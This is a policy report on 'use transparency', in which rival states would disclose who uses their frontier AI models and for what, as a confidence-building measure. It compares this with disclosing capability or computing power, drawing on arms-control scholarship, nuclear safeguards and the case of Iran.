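# Transparency about how frontier AI is used, as reassurance between rival states

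## What is use transparency, and what would it disclose?

Use transparency means disclosing who uses a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model, for what purpose and under what controls. It would serve as reassurance between states that distrust each other, such as the United States and China. Each government would tell the other where and for whom its most capable models are used, without revealing how good they are or how its engineers built them.

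Suppose a government learns, from satellite images and a leaked contract, that a rival is running a powerful general-purpose model in a data centre outside its capital. The model can summarise patients' records and find flaws in the software that controls a power grid. Both uses need the same chips, cooling plant and heavy supply of electricity, so the building looks the same from above. Analysts cannot tell whether the model serves hospitals, a military cyber unit or both. The minister deciding whether to put her own network defenders on alert has to rely mostly on what she already believed about the rival.

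*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem more generally. Knowing that someone has the technology does not reveal how they intend to use it, because developers can adapt one base model to very different jobs. The military jobs the paper lists include summarising intelligence, labelling satellite images, selecting targets, automating cyber operations and even a role in nuclear command and control. It adds that lying is easier when the technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. Such a technology lacks what political scientists call distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use.

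### One model, many users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer trains it by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust a set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful text, code or images. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say a model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and that nobody can say with certainty why it made a particular choice. So even a spy who stole the weights would learn almost nothing from them about who was using the model.

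Inference means running a finished model. A user sends a request, chips process it using the model's weights, and the user gets an answer. The weights don't change between requests. The same copy of the model can write a summary for a nurse and look for a flaw in a router's software for an officer in the same second.

Fine-tuning is further, shorter training on selected material that fits a general model to a particular job. Developers also add model safeguards, which are the training, filters and access rules that stop a model from serving certain requests. (These are different from nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.) Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken model safeguards. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes GPT-4Chan, a model someone made by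 fine-tuning the openly available GPT-J on posts from the forum 4Chan. Hugging Face hosted the model with a documentation card, then restricted access and eventually took it down.

### Why rivals would tell each other anything

International relations scholars have long called the minister's position a security dilemma. The steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe although neither meant to attack. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, describes an AI version in which a military that doubts the reliability of its own system may still rush it into service because it believes that others are rushing theirs.

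Reassuring a rival means lowering its estimate that one is preparing to harm it. Words alone do this badly, so states have developed confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that reduce uncertainty between them without limiting their arms. According to Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the term entered diplomatic language after the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. At Helsinki, 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe them, all voluntarily. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 is an earlier example, from before the term was in use.

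A neighbour that has been told about a military exercise can see tanks move and stay calm, while unannounced movements give it a reason to worry. Notice therefore makes innocent movements easier to recognise and surprise attacks a little harder to disguise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly contrasts transparency and cooperation with arms control, which involves agreed limits and reductions. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because Puscas also counts "constraint" measures as confidence-building. One example is the Vienna Document's cap on how often a state may hold exercises of more than 40,000 troops, though this cap restricts what an army does without limiting its size.

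### Capability, computing power and use

A state that wanted to reassure a rival about its AI could disclose any of three kinds of information. Capability transparency is disclosure of what a model can do, for example through test results. Disclosure of computing power covers how many chips the state has, where they are, and how much of their time goes to training. Use transparency covers who uses the model and for what purposes. Each would give the worried minister quite different information about the data centre outside the capital.

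| Disclosure | What the minister might learn | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model finds exploitable flaws in grid-control software in most test runs | Whether anyone is putting it to that work |
| Computing power | The site holds 20,000 AI chips, a tenth of them busy with training | What the other nine-tenths are doing, and for whom |
| Use | A hospital service and a cyber-defence unit both run the model there | Whether that is true, complete, and going to last |

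The figures in the table are made up. The distinction has a precedent outside AI. Puscas cites a group of government experts on outer space who in 2013 sorted transparency measures into those about capabilities and those about behaviours. Use is a behaviour. Computing power is mostly a capability, although how chips are split between training and inference is a behaviour.

### The parts of a declaration

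A declaration, for the purposes of use transparency, is one state's statement to another of where its models run, who runs them and what for. A full one would have seven parts:

- **Model**, down to the version, because a new version may arrive with new safeguards or none.
- **Operator**, meaning the body that runs the model. This is often not the developer, since a ministry can rent access from a company.
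- **Class of user:** what sort of people can send requests, and roughly how many. No state is likely to hand a rival their names.
- **Purpose.**
- **Controls:** the safeguards in force, who approves exceptions, what records the operator keeps.
- **Place.**
- **Date**, with a period of validity and a rule about notice of changes.

The example below is fictional, including its model, organizations and town. It has two entries because the hard case is one model with two customers.

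| Part | Hospital entry | Cyber entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Heron-3, January version | A copy of Heron-3, January version, fine-tuned on military network data |
| Operator | National Hospital Service | Network Defence Wing of the armed forces |
| Class of user | About 40,000 doctors and nurses | About 300 uniformed analysts |
| Purpose | Summarising patient records, drafting discharge letters | Finding and repairing flaws in the armed forces' own networks |
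| Controls | All of the developer's safeguards on, including refusal of requests for cyberattacks; no fine-tuning; logs kept for 12 months | Refusal of cyber requests off; a commanding officer approves each outside tool the model may use; logs kept for 12 months |
| Place | Eastport data centre, hall 1 | Eastport data centre, hall 2 |
| Date | 1 March, valid one year; 30 days' notice of changes | 1 March, valid one year; 30 days' notice of changes |

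Someone with enough access could in principle test most of these lines. The stated purpose is different, because the 300 analysts in the cyber entry could turn from their own networks to someone else's and the entry's other six lines would still be accurate. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both begin with the same work of finding it. A reader of the cyber entry still learns that a military unit has a copy of the model with its refusals off, which is more than the satellite image showed.

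The outer-space experts also proposed a test for any such measure, which Puscas reproduces. A measure should specify who carries it out, what exactly they do, and why, when and how, and it should specify the same for confirming that a state has done so. The specimen form covers all of this for carrying out the measure but none of it for confirmation, including who would visit Eastport and what they could measure there.

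Engineers who work on checking AI agreements use the word "declared" in a narrower sense. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a state (the "Prover") declares a workload, meaning a job run on AI chips, to the state checking it (the "Verifier"). The declaration includes claims such as which training code, data and intermediate results went into a set of weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concerns evidence that a data centre ran no undeclared workloads. Its method does not address which workloads a rule should allow or whether the declared ones comply. In a workload declaration, both entries in the specimen would count as inference on near-identical copies of one model. A use declaration adds the operator, class of user and purpose, which would matter most to the minister.

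### Who has proposed it

There is no standard proposal for use transparency between rival states, and the specimen does not follow an existing format. Documents written for other purposes contain relevant passages, and some of these come close to proposing such transparency.

The 2021 CNAS report includes an early proposal similar to use transparency. It suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, in which states would share information about deployments in disputed areas, covering the operator, place and perhaps date. It also recommends that militaries publish how they test AI systems but keep the systems' technical capabilities secret. This follows the American approach to legal reviews of weapons, which is to promote strict reviews without sharing those of particular weapons.

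In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the broad class of adaptable models that includes frontier models. The proceedings, by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, list crisis hotlines, incident sharing, documentation through model and system cards, labels that trace AI-made content to its source, joint adversarial testing, table-top exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. Most of these measures concern the models themselves or channels for communication.

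Shoker and colleagues address use in two places. The first is their discussion of system cards, which describe a model's *intended* use cases. These are the developer's account of what its product is for, so a fully accurate card could still omit that a cyber command had bought access. They acknowledge that the cards are also weak between adversaries, who may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do. The second is a short passage on policies and procedures, where they suggest that states could publicly name the officials responsible for approving the development, acquisition and use of "potentially worrisome capabilities". They say this would reveal less sensitive information than publishing the standards themselves. It would identify the officials to a rival without disclosing what uses they approve.

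The 2024 essay by some of the same people contains one of the clearest statements of the problem of unknown use, but oddly it recommends exchanging test results, which show capability. Shoker and colleagues give two reasons: states are unlikely to accept new rules without a scientific baseline, and test results reveal little about how a developer built the model. Neither reason concerns intent. A government that had read its rival's test results would know more about what the rival's AI could do, but not how the rival intended to use it.

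Puscas's study for UNIDIR lists ten possible measures, from national AI strategies to legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons. None is a declaration of who uses which model. The closest are talks between militaries, which could cover uses other than weapons, and measures specific to an application or domain, under which states might jointly promise to keep AI out of certain contexts. At a workshop in May 2024, delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored the ideas from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. The domain-specific promises got 3.6 for impact and 3.2 for acceptability. Publishing how a state conducts its legal reviews got 3.0 for acceptability, against 3.3 for paying to train reviewers, which Puscas reads as a possible sign that states are less inclined to share information about their own processes. She calls the scores illustrative, and gaps of a few tenths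 among a select group of delegates are weak evidence. Still, a use declaration would require states to disclose much more than how they conduct legal reviews of weapons.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more direct. The Board is a group of independent scientists whose views are not necessarily the UN's. It defines verification as the ability to attest to claims about how AI systems are developed and used, and its examples include a system's "uses at inference time". A later list of things to verify includes location and whether a particular industry, such as healthcare, finance or the military, is using a system. That is very nearly the minister's question. But the paper is about checking claims, and it does not set out who would declare such uses to whom, or in what detail. Most of its technical discussion concerns computing power, which the Board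 regards as one of the most promising routes to verification.

The plan that most resembles an actual exchange comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. An appendix to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sketches stages by which the United States and China might reach such a halt. In Stage Two, the two countries make annual confidential disclosures to each other about "high-consequence AI systems". These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations and capacities of data centres, but would expressly exclude weights and algorithms. Each side would also give the other advance notice of training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. The stated aim is to reduce "the risk of misunderstanding rapid AI developments as signs of imminent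 aggression", which is almost what this report means by reassurance.

Stage Two matches the specimen on model, purpose, place and something like date, but has no line for operator, class of user or controls. It puts purpose and capabilities on the same line, so a state would disclose what its systems can do along with what they are for. Scher and colleagues call the stages a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and they treat Stage Two as a step towards verified limits on training. A government that wanted the reassurance but rejected the limits would be using Stage Two without the goal it is meant to lead to.

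These documents also share contributors, although they come from different institutions. Miles Brundage and Robert Trager contributed to the 2023 workshop proceedings and took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN brief. Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, was also at the roundtable. The agreement among the documents therefore partly reflects discussion among the same people.

Most related proposals ask states to disclose something other than how they use AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that rivals share the locations of major data centres and updates on their internal AI capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes reassuring states that there are no secret chip clusters or training runs. For exchanges between Washington and Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives high priority to methods of testing for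 dangerous capabilities, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours regular sharing of research on how to assess and reduce the risks of models. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university institute, considers preventing misuse by nonstate actors the most promising area for the renewed dialogue between the two governments, and suggests confidence-building measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. This focus is closer to how AI is used, though mainly by people outside either government.

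*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals with future use. It examines how a state with a commanding lead in AI, with the United States as the main case, could commit in advance not to use that lead to trample other countries, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the specifications that govern a model's behaviour. Such a commitment and a use declaration would depend on each other to some degree, because a state's promises about future use are hard to believe if it won't disclose its current use. According to the paper, how countries could show each other that their systems have the promised properties is still an open technical problem.

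## Why disclose use instead of capability?

A government that shows a rival how capable its models are gives the rival information it can exploit. A list of who uses the models might reassure the rival while giving it less to exploit. Arms control scholars worked out most of this reasoning for weapons decades before frontier models existed.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that a state can arm itself without frightening its neighbours if the forces it needs for protection are useless for attack. Forts with fixed guns, for example, cannot cross a border. Where offensive and defensive forces differ, and defence is at least as strong as attack, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy. They also get warning, because an aggressor has to develop and deploy offensive weapons before it can attack. The warning is useful only if those weapons are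 hard to disguise and take a fair amount of time to acquire, which Jervis thought was almost always true.

Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars argued about whether offensive and defensive weapons differed at all. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman, thought the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. The French foreign minister agreed, and concluded that the only way to tell was to ask what the country holding the weapon intended. That is close to the argument for use transparency. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still classify most cases without a precise dividing line. Jervis leans towards Simon, since observers can often judge whether a weapon is *more* useful for attack than for defence even if it serves for both. It is hard to see how anyone would make that judgement about the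 flaw-finding model in the specimen's cyber entry.

### What inspectors learn besides

A state that can't tell from outside what a rival has could ask to inspect it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why states seldom agree to this. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of its output, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing to stop. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state can always choose to open its territory to the other side. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how best to attack the base. A workable deal therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting state a large military advantage.

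Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches. As long as the arming state keeps its territory closed, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose. S is the total value the deal saves the two states, and so the most the watching state could offer for good behaviour. The cheat loses S if its arming succeeds, which happens with probability λ in each period and is then obvious to everyone, or if its arming fails but the rival notices the attempt, which happens with probability τ. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. W is what a newly armed state could get from a conflict, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of arming. The factor δ discounts the next period.

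Suppose, for illustration, that arming has a one-in-ten chance of success per period. A cheating state would forfeit its reward 19% of the time if spies working from outside noticed one failed attempt in ten, and 82% of the time if inspectors inside the country noticed eight in ten. But the inspectors also improve the watching state's prospects in a war and worsen the other side's. Past some point, the watching state does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

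Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three sets of rivalries, which together account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the findings to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them. The most successful limits of that period covered only capital ships, which each side could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to arms that each side could monitor on its own. The Iraqi case should also make the minister from the opening example cautious, since a rival that refuses to open its data centre may simply fear how visitors would use what they learned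 about its layout.

In these terms, a use declaration is a voluntary report, which Coe and Vaynman count as a form of monitoring. It is attractive because disclosing that a hospital service runs Heron-3, for example, hardly changes who would win a war. It is less clear that such a disclosure raises τ, the chance of noticing a cheat, because a state that has turned its model on a rival's power grid will leave that out. Part of the reason a declaration poses little risk to the state making it is that it reveals little if nobody checks it. Coe and Vaynman also warn that voluntary reports may support inferences about what a state left out. If a government declared seven customers when everyone believed it had nine, others would start looking for the missing two.

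### Where AI falls among other technologies

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) moves the question from attack and defence to military and civilian use, and tests it against history. It scores a technology on two scales, one of which is distinguishability. The table lists the four attributes of distinguishability with a historical example of each. The right-hand column applies the attributes one by one to a frontier model, which Vaynman and Volpe do not do.

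| Attribute | Historical example | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Warships differ from merchant ships in size, shape and material | A hospital and a cyber unit need the same chips, cooling and power |
| Development pathway | Bomb and reactor programmes run together until the last stage, when engineers build the weapon | One training run serves both; the paths part at fine-tuning, if they part at all |
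| Doctrine and deployment | Missiles stood in silos, space rockets on open launch pads | Users, networks and model safeguards may differ |
| Speed of conversion | Civilian spacecraft could quickly become anti-satellite weapons | New instructions, new access rules or a software update may be enough |

Their other scale is integration, which they judge by how many different jobs a technology does and how cheap each further unit is. When distinguishability is low, a rival has to see more before it can be sure, and high integration makes each inspection riskier for the inspected state because the inspectors also learn about other things. Someone checking that a civilian factory makes no armed drones would also learn how its owners design power systems and how many military drones the country could build in a war. An atomic energy plant is separate from most of a state's other activities, so a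 visitor there learns little about tanks or aircraft.

They applied the two scales to 24 weapons and weapon platforms, from railcars to cyber weapons. Some of these changed character over time, so they studied 29 episodes in all.

Technologies gave negotiators the least trouble when they had few uses and their military and civilian versions were easy to tell apart. Rockets illustrate this best because they moved into this group. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme shared boosters and launch facilities with the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both space and military sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on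 limits.

Six episodes concern technologies that have few uses, but whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel and bomb material, yet most states came to accept nuclear inspectors because the inspectors would learn little about anything else. West German officials worried in 1967 about industrial espionage, but also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that Bonn was not building a bomb. Early rockets, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles also belong to this group, but did not lead to agreements.

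The largest group, sixteen episodes, involves technologies with the opposite mix. Ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles are widespread but easy to recognise, so states could rely on their own intelligence or on narrowly limited inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspections.

That leaves five widely integrated technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". The only arms control agreement they find in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons.

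They predict that AI will fall in the dead zone. Military systems will look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose buried in source code, and states will refuse to show that code because it might reveal other military or commercial secrets. They expect these obstacles to remain even after governments better understand what AI can do in war.

The forecast is plausible, but the data behind it are thinner than the 24 technologies suggest, and AI is not one of them. Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and platforms that carry weapons, leaving out components, enabling technologies and means of production. In an appendix they score some of the excluded technologies, and both semiconductors and high-performance computers come out hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They don't count these as support for their theory, because states had little reason to limit them, so the lack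 of treaties proves little. The prediction about AI therefore extrapolates from five episodes, which Vaynman and Volpe coded themselves, to a kind of technology they had excluded. It also concerns treaties that limit arms. Transparency about use does not limit anything, so a state could in principle offer it inside the dead zone, though the disclosure would still put it at some disadvantage.

### Managing behaviour, and banning some of it

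Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could get around the dead zone by managing behaviour instead of limiting capability. Governments would monitor the effects of what other states do, rather than what they build or own. A state can see that its power grid has gone down without inspecting anybody's servers. Vaynman and Volpe admit that the response would come only after the damage, but they think states might accept this because it would avoid many of the problems of detection and disclosure.

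Use transparency also concerns behaviour, but it keeps much of the inspection problem that this suggestion would avoid. Watching effects is easy because observers can wait until there is something to see. A use declaration is supposed to reassure the minister *before* anything happens, and to check whether it is true she would need access to the data centre, with all the exposure that brings.

States could also ban particular military applications of AI, according to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), provided they agree clearly on which ones and can verify compliance. The paper considers a total ban on military AI unworkable. Its most useful precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently but does not limit a laser's power. The ban therefore depends on intended use,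 and the paper judges it a success. The paper's wider history of arms control is less encouraging. Complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Britain and Germany at first bombed only military targets in the Second World War, until German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Arms control has also worked best for weapons of modest military value, and few governments now think of AI that way.

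A ban of this kind would provide a standard for judging the purpose stated in a declaration. Without a rule, "finding and repairing flaws in our own networks" is simply information. If a rule barred models from taking part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, for example, a state could declare that none of its models does so, and a false statement would then be a breach. However, Lamberth and Scharre point out that an adversary probably could not observe AI's role in nuclear command and control. Rules about behaviour suit an autonomous ship, whose manoeuvres other crews can watch, much better than software inside a bunker.

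### The case for capability, and for computing power

The argument for capability transparency starts from the idea that danger lies in what a model can do. A model that can plan an attack on a power grid keeps that ability even if its users change or officials change their minds. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) suggest in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the design of AI systems may be starting to shape world order as much as their users' choices do. They add that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. A use declaration would miss a decision to publish a model's weights, because nobody can list the users afterwards.

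Another strength of capability claims is that someone else can repeat the tests. If a government reports that its model solved 60 of 100 problems in a biology test, a trusted outsider with access to the model can give it the same problems and compare the results. Claims about purpose cannot be checked this way. However, the outsider would learn only what the testers managed to get the model to do, which may be less than it can do, and the result would cover only one version with one set of safeguards.

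One drawback of disclosing capability test results is that they reveal whether a state is ahead of its rival or behind. States have reasons to hide either, and Britain feared exposing its weaknesses between the wars. Results may also teach the rival something. Shoker and colleagues say test scores reveal little about how a developer built a model, which is probably right, but a score also shows that an ability is achievable and worth pursuing. Some tests are themselves dangerous to share, because a set of working attacks on grid-control software is useful to anyone who wants to attack a grid. The results may also alarm the rival instead of reassuring it. A minister who learns that a rival's model breaks into grid-control software in most test runs has more reason to put her defenders on alert.

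Computing power is the more physical option because chips can be counted. Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on chips could work even if some leaked through, because a violator would need a great many to train a leading model. The approach weakens after training, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it without repeating the original training. They also note that efficiency gains erode any fixed threshold. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months. These observations date from 2023, but the important one here is the gap between training and running a model. Computing power is easiest to monitor during training, before a model has users. A rival learns least from monitoring it once the model is in use, when the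 same data center may serve both hospitals and cyber units.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same two scales to argue for a narrower agreement. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but think a project to build superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is different. Such a project would need the very largest data centres, which makes it distinguishable, and no economy or army would depend on it until it succeeded. States could reduce the exposure further by keeping its training clusters away from the chips that run military models. Katzke and Futerman concede that cheaper training, or training spread over many sites, would undermine this.

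They also argue that checks on such a project need not be very good, because each state would rather hold back than race as long as the other holds back too. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above one in nine. The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to one in two, and many officials in Washington and Beijing may think racing alone is worth at least 9.

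| What a state discloses | What it gives away | How a rival could check | How long it stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The size of a lead or lag, and which abilities are within reach | Repeat the tests, given access to the model | Until the next version or round of fine-tuning |
| Computing power | Location and scale of sites that an enemy might strike | Satellite images, chip sales, visits | Months, since data centres take time to build |
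| Use | Which services and units depend on which model, and where | Very little from outside | Possibly hours |

Disclosing use does badly in the last two columns, and it isn't clearly the best in the second. A test result describes one model, however many ministries have adopted it, while a full declaration of use grows with every customer. If a state has built AI into its hospitals, tax offices and air defences, that declaration would show a rival what to disable first. The integration problem is therefore worse for disclosing use than for disclosing capability. Declaring states could protect themselves with vague entries ("health services, several regions"), but the minister would then learn less.

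### From "cannot be distinguished" to "disclose the use"

Advocates of use transparency often argue that states should disclose what their AI systems are for because inspectors cannot tell a military system from a civilian one by examining it. The evidence above largely supports the claim about inspection. But the case for disclosure also assumes that a model's present use gives a rival some guide to its use next week.

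Deployment is one of the four attributes of distinguishability, so there is some basis for disclosing use. Rockets became easier to tell apart partly because the two governments put missiles in silos and left space launchers on pads. A declaration that separates hall 1 from hall 2 at Eastport tries to do something similar with paperwork. But the fourth attribute, speed of conversion, makes AI uses harder to tell apart. Nobody can turn a silo into a space centre overnight, but updating software is far quicker than building a missile, as Lamberth and Scharre note, and a state could do it as soon as the inspectors had left. They consider devices that would monitor continuously for changes, but warn that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict might set off an alarm that others would read as cheating.

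Vaynman and Volpe say they weigh conflicting attributes case by case. That may understate the problem for AI, because these two attributes are not independent. A deployment pattern is informative only while it lasts. If a unit can give the hospital's model a new job in an afternoon, knowing that it served the hospital that morning would not reassure a rival for long.

The inequality from Coe and Vaynman shows the same thing. They assume short periods and a small chance of arming successfully in any one of them, so that the watching state has time to react. If "arming" instead means retasking a model, and succeeds nine times in ten within a single period, the cheat forfeits its reward 91% of the time with spies alone and 98% with inspectors. Inspectors now add seven percentage points, down from 63, mostly because the arming is finished and visible before their reports could matter. The expected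 gain from cheating, before costs, is also nine times larger. This pushes the model beyond what it was made for, and retasking a chatbot is a much smaller thing than building a missile force, but it still seems right that monitoring deters best when the thing it monitors changes slowly, as data centres do.

The United States has relied on stated use before, for a technology that could be converted quickly. During the anti-satellite talks of the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators frequently asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned systems. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans answered that the shuttle would not serve as an anti-satellite weapon in any respect, but struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to verify this. The talks stalled. Vaynman and Volpe describe this as a failure of verification, and it was also a declaration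 of use that did not reassure the Soviets.

Some uses are probably slower to change than others. Connecting a model to a missile-warning network takes approvals, engineering and trained crews, while pointing a coding assistant at a stranger's server may take little more than a new instruction. A declaration would be more useful for uses that change slowly, but how long each use takes to change has to be measured. For uses that can change quickly, the specimen form's notice rule would make an honest government wait 30 days before giving the Network Defence Wing a new task, but would not delay one that meant to cheat.

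## What happened when earlier agreements relied on declared purpose?

Governments relied on stated purposes long before frontier AI. Four agreements, all formally still in force, treat the same material or activity differently depending on its purpose. A state may enrich uranium for a reactor but not for a bomb, make a poisonous chemical for dyes but not for shells, and grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to spread disease. It may also gather troops near a border for training, which its neighbours will tolerate as long as they believe that is the reason. The agreements handle doubts about purpose in different ways, and their records range from fairly good to very bad.

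### Nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and allows the states it bars to run reactors and enrichment plants. Those states declare to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the quantity, form and location of their nuclear material and the designs of the plants that hold it. Inspectors compare the operators' books with their own counts and measurements, and rely on cameras and seals between visits. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

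IAEA inspectors can check for diversion of nuclear material without finding out what a state intends. The agency's safeguards glossary defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". If eight kilograms of plutonium are missing, the state has to explain where the plutonium went, and the agency does not have to show that someone is building a bomb. The system therefore relies mostly on accounting for material rather than judging its purpose.

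Bookkeeping needs thresholds, such as the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material a state might need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The first three columns below come from the current glossary. The last gives the detection goals from the agency's 2001 edition, although the agency now sets targets state by state.

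| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides and other unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

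The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time. For the most dangerous material, detection time was a month, at least three times the seven to ten days needed to turn the metal into weapon parts. A well-prepared state could have finished the parts before the next scheduled check. It would still have had to move the material and assemble the weapon, which conversion time leaves out, but the margin was thin even for a technology that people think of as slow.

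A larger failure was that inspectors concentrated on declared sites and learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been running a weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA then began checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Completeness has proved much harder to establish than correctness. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

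Iran's case shows how much checking a declared purpose depends on access. In June 2025 the head of the IAEA said that it could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve open questions. Iran held over 400 kg of highly enriched uranium at the time. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended inspections. According to an EU statement to the agency's board (EEAS, 2025), inspectors had lost access to every safeguarded site except the Bushehr power plant and could no longer keep track of the uranium. Newsday reported that by early 2026 the agency was relying on commercial satellite images. These showed regular traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan that Iran had used to store enriched material, and activity at two enrichment sites, but the agency said that without access it could not confirm "the nature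 and the purpose of the activities". In June 2026 it was still calling the lack of access a proliferation concern, according to CNA's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026).

The agreements also allow some military uses. For example, a state may take nuclear material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine's reactor. It has to tell the agency, promise not to use the material for explosives, and agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances inspectors will stay away. The exemption covers only particular material, and only while it is in that activity. A military that wanted to keep its use of an AI model out of a declaration could in principle accept similar terms, but its rival would have no physical material to measure when the exemption ended.

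### Did inspection of West Germany reassure Moscow?

West Germany gave up making nuclear weapons in 1954, so by 1967 Moscow had had its declaration of peaceful purpose for more than a decade, yet it still wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some West German officials thought in 1967 that inspections would reassure Moscow, but Bonn was far from accepting them under the treaty. *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), a memo from the US State Department's intelligence chief, reported that the cabinet was understood to have agreed in January not to oppose the treaty, which only spurred its opponents on. An American briefing paper from April, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), noted that the Germans saw little benefit in the treaty.

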